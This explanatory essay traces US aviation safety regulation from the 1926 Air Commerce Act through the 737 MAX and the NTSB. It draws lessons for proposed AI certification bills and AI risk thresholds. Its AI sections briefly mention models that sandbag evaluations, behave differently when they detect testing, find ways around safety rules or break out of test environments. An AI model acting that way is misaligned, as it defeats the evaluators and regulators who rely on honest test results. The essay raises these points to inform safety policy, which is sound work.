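The 1926 Act also required the Secretary to "make public the causes of accidents". The Branch released a few detailed reports but switched to publishing statistics twice a year after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, follows the argument over this policy, which began well before the famous crash that ended it.

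In September 1929 an airliner crashed in New Mexico, and one of the state's senators, Sam Bratton, asked for the findings. The department would provide them only in confidence. Clarence Young, who ran the Branch, argued that witnesses would say less if their words might end up in court. His argument had some merit. In one case, investigators could not explain a fatal crash until a friend of the dead pilot admitted privately that the two had been drinking before takeoff.

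But the secrecy also suited the industry. The Secretary of Commerce admitted telling an airline what had caused an accident, though the department would not tell the victims' families. In January 1930, after a crash that killed seven people, the airline's employees destroyed the wreckage overnight. A federal supervisor had given them permission and defended the decision by saying, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public." The Branch was supposed to both promote and police aviation, and here those duties conflicted.

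In May 1930 the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of every accident since the Act passed. That August, Young conceded that the policy was "rapidly becoming untenable".

On March 31, 1931, a TWA Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard. Among them was Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the best-known men in American sport. Newspapers covered the story for days and demanded an explanation, which the Branch gave three days after the crash.

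The Branch first suggested, wrongly, that ice had broken a propeller and the vibration had torn off the wing. Searchers then found the propeller buried beneath the engine. Five days later the Branch said ice had disabled the instruments and blamed the pilot for overstressing the wing while pulling out of a dive. Investigators eventually found defects in the wing. According to Woolard, moisture had weakened the glue that held its wooden parts together.

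On May 4 the Branch took that model, the F-10A, out of passenger service. Most of the planes later returned, but the public distrusted them and the inspections the Branch now required were expensive. Time's *Grounded* reported that Fokker's American factory never recovered. The penalty was much heavier than the modest average losses in event studies of later crashes. Passengers could avoid the F-10A because they knew which plane had failed, and the Branch had publicly confirmed that something was wrong with it.

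Senators had been attacking the policy of secrecy for a year and a half when the Rockne crash exposed a weak wing and poor inspection and made the policy impossible to defend. The law did not change until June 1934, when Congress gave investigators the power to summon witnesses and required a public statement of the probable cause after any accident that killed or seriously injured someone. Congress also barred lawyers from using the reports as evidence in lawsuits. This compromise weakened liability a little in return for more candid testimony, and it remains part of American accident investigation.

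### Senator Cutting and the Act of 1938

A scandal over airmail contracts did more than any one crash to bring about the law that replaced the 1926 Act. Most airlines depended on mail income. In February 1934 President Roosevelt canceled the contracts, which the previous administration had awarded in meetings with the largest airlines, and had the Army fly the mail instead. About a dozen Army airmen died within a few months. That June, Congress returned the mail to private airlines in a law that also set up a commission to recommend a new aviation policy.

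The commission reported in January 1935 and called for an independent regulator. That same week, Senator Pat McCarran introduced a bill to create one. The bill would have taken safety rules away from the Department of Commerce. Roosevelt preferred to give aviation to the agency that regulated railroads, and the bill made little progress.

On May 6, 1935, a TWA airliner crashed in bad weather near Atlanta, Missouri. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, blamed poor forecasting and misjudgments by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. A Senate committee chaired by Royal Copeland blamed faulty navigation aids, which the Bureau operated.

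The Bureau had been short of money. In 1933 it had cut the staff of its inspection service by 15 percent and halved the power of the rotating lights that guided pilots at night. At the Senate hearings, an investigator testified that the Bureau had "economized to a hazardous extent", according to Time's *Safety Search*. It is still unclear whether better equipment would have saved Cutting's plane, but the Bureau could not settle the question impartially because it would have been judging its own equipment.

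Congress took three more years to act. The bills of 1935 died in 1936 while government departments fought over who should control aviation. Five major crashes followed in one December and January, as Time's *Crash of the Week* recounted. The Department of Commerce summoned some 200 industry leaders to Washington to find out why. The airlines had formed a trade association, and its president, Edgar Gorrell, lobbied hard for a new law.

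The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved safety regulation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority. It also created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents free of pressure from the industry or the rest of the government. This dealt with the problem that Cutting's death had exposed. But the Act also gave the government control of airline routes and fares, which sheltered established airlines from new competitors and gave them good commercial reasons to support the Act.

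The separation lasted only two years. In 1940 Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which also wrote the safety rules. A second agency took charge of air traffic control, licensing and enforcement, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*. If a crash raised doubts about a safety rule, the investigators would again be examining their own agency's work.

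### The Grand Canyon and the Act of 1958

Airlines set up the first air traffic control center, at Newark in December 1935, because the Bureau of Air Commerce could not afford to. The government took over the airlines' centers the following year. Controllers followed each flight on maps, using positions that pilots reported by radio. Twenty years later, controllers still worked this way over much of the country, although there were many more planes, flying much faster.

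On June 30, 1956, a United Airlines DC-7 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes had left Los Angeles within minutes of each other and were flying in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic. A controller in Salt Lake City had information that both crews expected to cross the same line at 10:31, at 21,000 feet. But controllers had no duty to warn pilots in uncontrolled airspace, so nobody told the crews.

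The collision showed the public what officials already knew, that little of the sky was being monitored. A House subcommittee had opened hearings in January 1956, five months before the crash, after a government report the previous year (FAA, 2022). Its topics included air traffic control, the arrival of passenger jets, and how the government organized its aviation work. In February, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan a modern system.

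The collision made it easier to get money for radar and more controllers. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, but a year later Congress had still not passed a law to create one. In April 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, one of several collisions that AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* describes. A month later, a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland. The next day, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August.

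These collisions revealed that military and civilian controllers were running separate systems in the same airspace, a problem that more radar alone would not have solved. The Act put both kinds of traffic under a new Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency also took over safety rulemaking from the CAB, which continued to investigate accidents.

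Deaths in air crashes gave Congress a reason to pass the laws of 1938 and 1958, and without those deaths the bills might have waited years longer. But commissions and officials had already worked out the main remedies. Otherwise, Congress would have been designing a regulator in the weeks after a disaster, when even the cause may be uncertain, as the Rockne investigation showed.

### The accident rate since 1929

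Issues in Science and Technology gives round figures for fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown, up to the 1970s. The last row is an estimate based on the magazine's statement that American airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the past 15 years. It assumes one fatal accident in each of the other five. The right-hand column shows how many fatal accidents a year each rate would produce at today's traffic of about 7.3 billion miles a year.

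| Period | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown | Fatal accidents a year at today's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1920s | 100 | 7,300 |
| 1930s | 10 | 730 |
| 1950s | 1 | 73 |
| 1970s | 0.1 | 7 |
| Past 15 years | about 0.005 | 1 every 3 years |

The figures are too rough to show the effect of any one law. The first figure seems to reflect 1929, an unusually bad year, which makes the later fall look steeper. The last figure leaves out crashes that killed only crew or people on the ground.

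On the estimate in the table, flying has become about twenty times safer since the 1970s. The same magazine article claims another 1,000-fold improvement over that period. That can't be right, because it would mean one fatal accident in about 140 years of flying at today's volume, and in January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

### How much of the fall came from rules

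Woolard argues that lasting improvement in safety required the creation of the FAA in 1958 and of a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in 1967. In this view, better technology and training saved lives because the FAA could make them compulsory and the NTSB could report when they failed.

Judging by the long series of accident rates, the way federal oversight was organized probably mattered less than Woolard suggests. The accident rate had already fallen about a hundredfold by the 1950s, before either agency existed. This included a roughly tenfold fall between the 1930s and the 1950s, mostly under the divided arrangement of 1940 that reformers found so unsatisfactory. Rules may still have mattered, since federal officials had been licensing pilots and approving designs all along.

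Aircraft also changed greatly. In the early 1930s, manufacturers moved from wood and fabric to all-metal airliners with more efficient propellers, and by 1942 one of these, the Douglas DC-3, made up 80 percent of the American airline fleet. Radio beacons let pilots find their way in cloud. Passenger jets entered American service in October 1958, two months after the Federal Aviation Act. Jet engines are much more reliable than the large piston engines they replaced, so some of the improvement after 1958 that people credit to the FAA must be due to the new engines. New designs also brought new dangers, as the early crashes of the British Comet showed.

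Airlines sometimes sought safer aircraft for commercial reasons before the rules required them. In 1932 TWA asked manufacturers for a new airliner that could take off safely after losing an engine, a request that led to the DC-3. The government did not require airliners to be able to keep flying with a dead engine, at night and over rough country, until October 1934. The rule would have mainly affected airlines that had not bought such planes. In this case, a large airline showed that a safer aircraft was practical, and the regulator then required other airlines to meet a similar standard.

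Rules cannot always be separated from technology, even in principle. The 1926 Act funded lights and weather reports and also set up pilot licensing. Radar, originally a military technology, prevents collisions between airliners only if someone pays for stations and requires pilots to follow a controller's instructions.

Private and other small-scale flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At an average of 130 miles an hour, that is about 8 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, close to the airlines' rate in the 1930s. Private pilots today have satellite navigation and live weather maps, which airlines in the 1930s lacked. But they have lighter training requirements than airline pilots and usually fly alone in planes with a single piston engine. Better navigation has evidently not been enough to make private flying as safe as today's airlines, but this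 comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to rules.

Airlines around the world fly the same few makes of jet, but Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has found much higher death rates per flight on airlines from poorer countries. Weak regulation is one likely reason, but those countries also tend to have less money for training, airports and air traffic control.

### Safety after airline deregulation

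In 1978 Congress phased out the control over fares and routes that it had created forty years earlier, but it left the FAA's safety rules in place. Deregulation is therefore a useful test of the fear that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance and training.

The safety record did not get worse. After a year-long study, a federal Aviation Safety Commission concluded in 1988 that flying in the United States had never been safer. The conservative Heritage Foundation cited this finding in *Two Cheers for the Aviation Safety Commission* (1988) to defend deregulation. But Office of Technology Assessment (1988), a report by Congress's research agency, also rated American commercial aviation's safety record among the best in the world.

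Neither judgment shows that competition was harmless, because accident rates had been falling for fifty years and might have fallen faster without it. The economist Nancy Rose looked for more direct evidence by comparing the finances of 35 American airlines with their safety records from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Financial pressure therefore seems to affect safety, even if the effect was too small to reverse the general improvement.

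Commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, were a particular worry because they took over service to many towns that larger airlines dropped after 1978. The FAA tightened its rules for them that year, and their accident rate fell over the following decade. The decline was probably due partly to the rules and partly to the larger, better-equipped planes the airlines bought as they grew.

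Airline deregulation increased price competition but kept the safety rules, and it is fairly good evidence that the two can coexist. Nobody has tested what would happen if a modern airline industry kept its jets, radar and training but the government stopped checking them. The closest American example is the period before 1926, but planes were so much worse then that it can't tell us how safe a modern industry would be without those checks.

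## Certification before use, and who does the checking

The design checks that began under the Air Commerce Act of 1926 have grown into today's type certification, which can take five years or more for an airliner. Certification suits unpriced risks because it comes before the harm. A firm that could never pay for a disaster still has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell its product.

### From application to grounding

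An American manufacturer and the FAA go through roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the two sides settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design has to meet. Most of these come from a standing code for large airliners. If the design has a feature that the code did not foresee, the FAA writes a special condition for it.
2. Engineers go through each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it failed, or acted when it shouldn't. They rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer they must show the failure to be.
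3. The manufacturer runs tests. It loads the wings to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and shows that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. FAA pilots fly some of the flight tests themselves.
4. For each rule, the FAA or someone it has authorized makes a finding that the design complies. The FAA then issues the type certificate.
5. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its factory can build copies that match the approved design. Each finished plane receives its own airworthiness certificate.
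6. Once the planes are in service, the manufacturer has to report dangerous defects. The FAA can order airlines to inspect or modify their planes, and in an emergency it can ground every aircraft of the type.

A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate, and many of the unchanged parts then only have to meet older rules. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified this way in 2017, by amending a certificate from 1967.

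### One failure in a billion hours

FAA rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance from 1988 limited the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recounts.

Regulators derived this number from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them.

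Test flights cannot show that a design meets the target. If a failure has probability *p* in each hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 percent. That requires *pn* to be about 3, so *n* must be about 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

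If *p* is one in a billion, the manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. Even the world's fleet of jet airliners, which flies very roughly 70 million hours a year, would need about four decades.

Engineers therefore divide the problem into pieces small enough to test. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that figure, and testing 100 sensors at once would take about four months. If the aircraft has two such sensors and can fly safely on either, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well below the target. Engineers combine hundreds of such estimates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a catastrophe back to the component failures that could cause it.

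This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one sensor failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, such as ice or a maintenance error, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all three of its hydraulic systems at once when fragments of a broken engine cut the lines.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic requirements, like the one-in-a-billion target, from deterministic ones, which a design must meet however unlikely the event. Regulators use both kinds. One deterministic requirement is that an airliner must be able to climb away safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff.

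Engineers usually don't assign software a failure rate, because it doesn't wear out and a bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Instead, the industry's standard for flight software prescribes how developers must specify, review and test their code, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, manufacturers' employees make most of the FAA's findings. During the MAX's certification, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016, four months before certifying the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to that unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

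The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, using readings from a single sensor on the outside of the plane. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. With that rating, the rules did not require a second sensor.

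In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. The inspector general found that Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. Airlines wanted a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and the FAA had already agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

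House investigators later found that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this but did not report it.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA sent pilots emergency instructions but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded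 for 20 months.

There is still a serious argument for delegation, because the people who designed a new aircraft know the most about it. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation had also been normal practice for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA could have missed the danger of MCAS even with more inspectors, since its engineers were working from an out-of-date description.

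But the Boeing employees who could have corrected that description depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in the delegated unit said they had felt undue pressure. A regulator can safely delegate checks to a manufacturer's experts only if those experts can give it bad news without risking their careers.

Congress tried to secure this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each member of a delegated unit and must check the assumptions about human reactions before delegating findings on a critical feature. The law also forbids managers from interfering with the unit's work. But an expert panel created by the law reported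 in 2024 that Boeing's reorganized unit still allowed retaliation through pay and layoffs.

The door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 exposed a weakness in manufacturing. The approved design was sound, but the plane had left the factory without four of the bolts that held the plug in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped MAX production at 38 a month. In the autumn of 2025 it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, a job the FAA had taken back after the earlier crashes. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks.

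### Two bills that would require checks before release

Members of Congress have proposed similar controls for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to type certification, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organizations would do the testing.

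The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The evaluators would also test a model before the company used it internally. A developer can put a new model to work on its own systems long before customers see it, whereas an unfinished airliner in the factory endangers hardly anyone. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

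| | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Manufacturer, with FAA staff and delegated employees making the findings | Withhold a certificate; ground the fleet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards; block release; issue emergency orders |
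| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

The draft would go beyond anything in aviation by letting the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Independent organizations avoid the conflict of interest in Boeing's delegated unit, but they can have a different one if developers choose and pay them, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Government evaluators avoid both conflicts, and those who work inside the company are more likely to learn that a model has changed since its last test. This matters for AI because developers often revise their models and connect them to new tools. But the government would have to hire people who understand the models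 and keep those people from adopting the company's point of view. In September, Schiff (2026) also praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Developers are trying to influence these rules, as Boeing and other manufacturers did. In October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law pushing the FAA to delegate more. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

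Timing is another difficulty. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. Boeing worked on the MAX certificate for five years, a period that would span many generations of AI models. Regulators could speed up certification by approving each new model as an amendment to the last, but developers, like Boeing, would then have a reason to present large changes as small ones.

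### Models with no fixed operating conditions

An airliner's certificate comes with limits on speed, weight and altitude that pilots must stay within. But people use the same AI model to write software, answer medical questions and run a company's accounts, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Critics of AI certification therefore ask what a certificate would cover.

Touzet and colleagues think there is a more fundamental problem than the number of uses. In a deterministic analysis, engineers pick a limited list of credible accidents and prove that the design can withstand each one. For advanced AI, they argue, nobody can draw up a complete and stable list, because new capabilities emerge unexpectedly and models can find ways around safety rules. Some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a model, cannot be tested directly. Developers also don't assemble a model from parts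 that they can examine separately, so they can't do what aircraft engineers do, which is to test components such as sensors and use the results to calculate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by certifying a model for one use at a time. This might work for a system that reads medical scans, because its maker can say who will use it and on what. It would do little to stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model to plan an attack, because the criminal would ignore the certificate's conditions.

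For catastrophes, it makes more sense to list the outcomes a developer must prevent. A July 2026 version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), since revised, took this approach. It defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone develop a chemical or biological weapon.

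The simplest way for a developer to meet such a requirement is to show that its model can't give an attacker the help they would need. Touzet and colleagues describe a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, breaking the claim down by attacker, method and target. If the argument holds, nobody has to list all the model's legitimate uses. The argument fails once models become capable enough to help, and developers then have to show that their safeguards will hold. Tests may also become less informative because a model, unlike an aircraft, might deliberately perform badly on them (known as sandbagging).

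### How often may a model fail?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act put numbers on how bad a catastrophe must be, but described its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Other industries specify both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding specified safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds do not measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

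Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. If the baseline includes models already on the market, the accepted level of risk can creep upward. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10 percent would multiply the original risk by 2.6, even if no single release looked alarming.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and it calls for a public process to choose one. It also notes that some of AI's new roles, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive a rate. Aviation regulators had such a record and needed only a rough guess to divide up the rate they derived from it. That guess has worked well for decades, so an AI regulator wouldn't need a perfect number either. But without an accident record,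 the regulator would have to justify its number mainly by what the public will tolerate.

A limit on AI failures would need a unit. At one failure per billion requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. A per-request limit would be reasonable for bad advice but far too lax for help with a biological weapon.

The number of tests required is less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft. Running 3 billion short requests would be expensive but possible, since computers can process them in parallel. But the rule of three holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use and testers notice every failure. Attackers deliberately choose unusual requests, and a model that can detect it is being tested may behave differently. Testing a model on 3 billion harmless questions would therefore provide almost no evidence about how it would respond to a request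 that a determined attacker had spent a month devising.

### What risk models can quantify

Researchers have begun to estimate the harm from AI using methods from nuclear power and aviation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps that start with specific scenarios and end with a range of expected losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments.

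Yearly damage from each kind of attack was estimated by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. For example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the total would rise fivefold, to about $500 million.

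Murray and colleagues took the starting figures from attacks in the years before criminals used AI much. They asked how the figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, then discussed and revised their answers. Because each expert had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different experts to produce estimates at scale.

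The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage rose much further in a hypothetical case where AI could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks, and that case is probably the better guide to current models. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase.

The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts roughly matched the human ones on probabilities, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the figures can hardly serve as a pass mark for a certificate. They are more useful for deciding which safeguards to work on first and for finding where experts disagree.

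Estimates of this kind can at least be checked against events, because cyberattacks are common. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely move, the model needs fixing. For rarer disasters, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may be a poor guide, since AI capabilities are changing so fast. Touzet and colleagues report that the paper's method uses broad bands of likelihood, and multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse does harm. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

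Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would produce the risk estimates, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit fixed in advance. This delegates the initial risk assessment to developers. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS looked acceptable on paper but was wrong, largely because of one assumption about how fast pilots react. An auditor would need to be able to question such assumptions and see the evidence the company had against them.

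Touzet and colleagues also argue that regulators should demand proof that the probability of harm from the most severe AI risks is zero, though they concede that nobody can supply such proof for current models. Aviation does not meet that standard either, since even its deterministic rules leave some chance of a crash. Its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is more attainable. Under that rule, a developer would have to show that if a model's training failed to make it refuse a dangerous request, another safeguard would stop it from complying. As with the DC-10's hydraulics, the second safeguard would help only if whatever defeated the first could not also defeat the second.

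### Released weights and the power to ground

When the FAA grounded the MAX, airlines parked 387 planes. A bill introduced in July 2026 would create a similar power over AI by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Such an order can work if the model runs on its developer's own computers. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues assume in their estimates that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous capabilities.

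Checking a model before release matters more if its weights will be published, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards, though some people conclude that certifying such models is futile. Evaluators could remove the safeguards and test the model without them, since some users will remove them too. A regulator could also require developers to offer a model from their own servers for some months before publishing the weights. That would provide a record of real use, but it would understate the risks because the safeguards would still have been in place.

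Neither measure helps if someone steals the weights or a developer abroad publishes them. The FAA can keep an uncertified foreign airliner out of American airports. The government could similarly bar American companies from using an uncertified foreign model. That would probably keep the model out of banks and hospitals, but criminals could still download it.

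## Accident investigation and near-miss reporting

A type certificate depends on predictions about how an aircraft and its pilots will behave. Some of these predictions turn out to be wrong, including Boeing's about how pilots would react on the 737 MAX. Aviation therefore has institutions that look for mistakes once aircraft are in service. They study crashes as well as near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

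### The safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American air accidents since 1967. It began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, whose rules and air traffic controllers the board often had to criticize. Congress made the board fully independent in a 1974 law.

A major investigation goes roughly like this:

1. Investigators travel to the site and secure the wreckage and the flight recorders.
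2. The board invites organizations with useful expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join as "parties". They supply engineers and data but may not send lawyers or insurers. The board writes the analysis itself.
3. The board publishes the basic facts, usually within about a month, and later most of the evidence.
4. After a year or two, the board's members vote in public on the probable cause and on recommendations.
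5. If a recommendation is for the FAA, the government has 90 days to reply. The board grades the reply and keeps track of what happens next.

The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, but it can't order anyone to change anything. One advantage is that, unlike the old Civil Aeronautics Board, it never has to judge its own safety rules. Witnesses may also talk more freely to people who can't fine them, and the board can recommend what it thinks is safest without working out who will pay. By its own count, more than 80 percent of its recommendations have led to action, though that figure counts trivial and expensive changes equally.

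Investigators depend heavily on flight recorders. One stores at least 88 measurements, such as speed and control positions, for the past 25 hours. Another records sound in the cockpit. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress required 25-hour voice recorders a few months later.

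### The mountain near Dulles Airport

One night in the autumn of 1974, a controller cleared a United Airlines crew for the approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, while they were still far away. They thought this meant they could descend at once, and they narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. After landing, they realized what had happened and reported it to United's new safety program. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it.

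Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The NTSB found that pilots and controllers understood the clearance differently. Many pilots assumed that a controller would not clear them until it was safe to descend, while controllers assumed that pilots were keeping clear of the ground themselves. The FAA then changed the rule so that a pilot cleared for an approach must stay at the last assigned altitude until the plane reaches a charted part of the route. It also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns of rising ground.

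The danger that the United crew reported led to a new rule only after another airline's passengers had died. In 1975 the FAA began collecting such reports itself to prevent a repeat. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the job passed to NASA, which knows a lot about aviation and has no power over pilots.

Anyone who works in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read it and sometimes phone the reporter for details. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then remove the names and send the reporter a dated receipt. They add many of the reports to a public database.

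The receipt gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who filed within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the reporter must have had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

NASA has received more than two million voluntary safety reports. They are useful for discovering dangers but poor for measuring them, because people choose whether to report. If reports of a confusing runway sign double, the sign may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have been talking about it and become more likely to report it.

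### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines also learn from flights that nobody thought worth reporting. Many download the recorder data after each flight and use software to flag anything unusual, such as a landing that was too fast. Since 2007, an FAA program has pooled this data with staff reports from dozens of airlines. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data under agreements that prevent the FAA from using it to punish anyone. An airline whose pilots keep getting ground-proximity warnings near one airport can find out whether its competitors' pilots get them too.

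The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government and industry set up in the late 1990s, has made the most use of such evidence. Its members studied past crashes of the deadliest types, including flights into high ground, and estimated how many each proposed remedy would have prevented. They then agreed on a list of remedies, most of which airlines and manufacturers adopted voluntarily. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on a commercial flight by 80 percent in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

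The FAA credits the team with only part of the fall and also mentions new aircraft and regulations. Those regulations required some of the team's own remedies, such as better ground alarms. Luck probably helped too. Two crashes in 1996 alone killed 340 people, and the record was likely to improve after such a bad period whatever anyone did.

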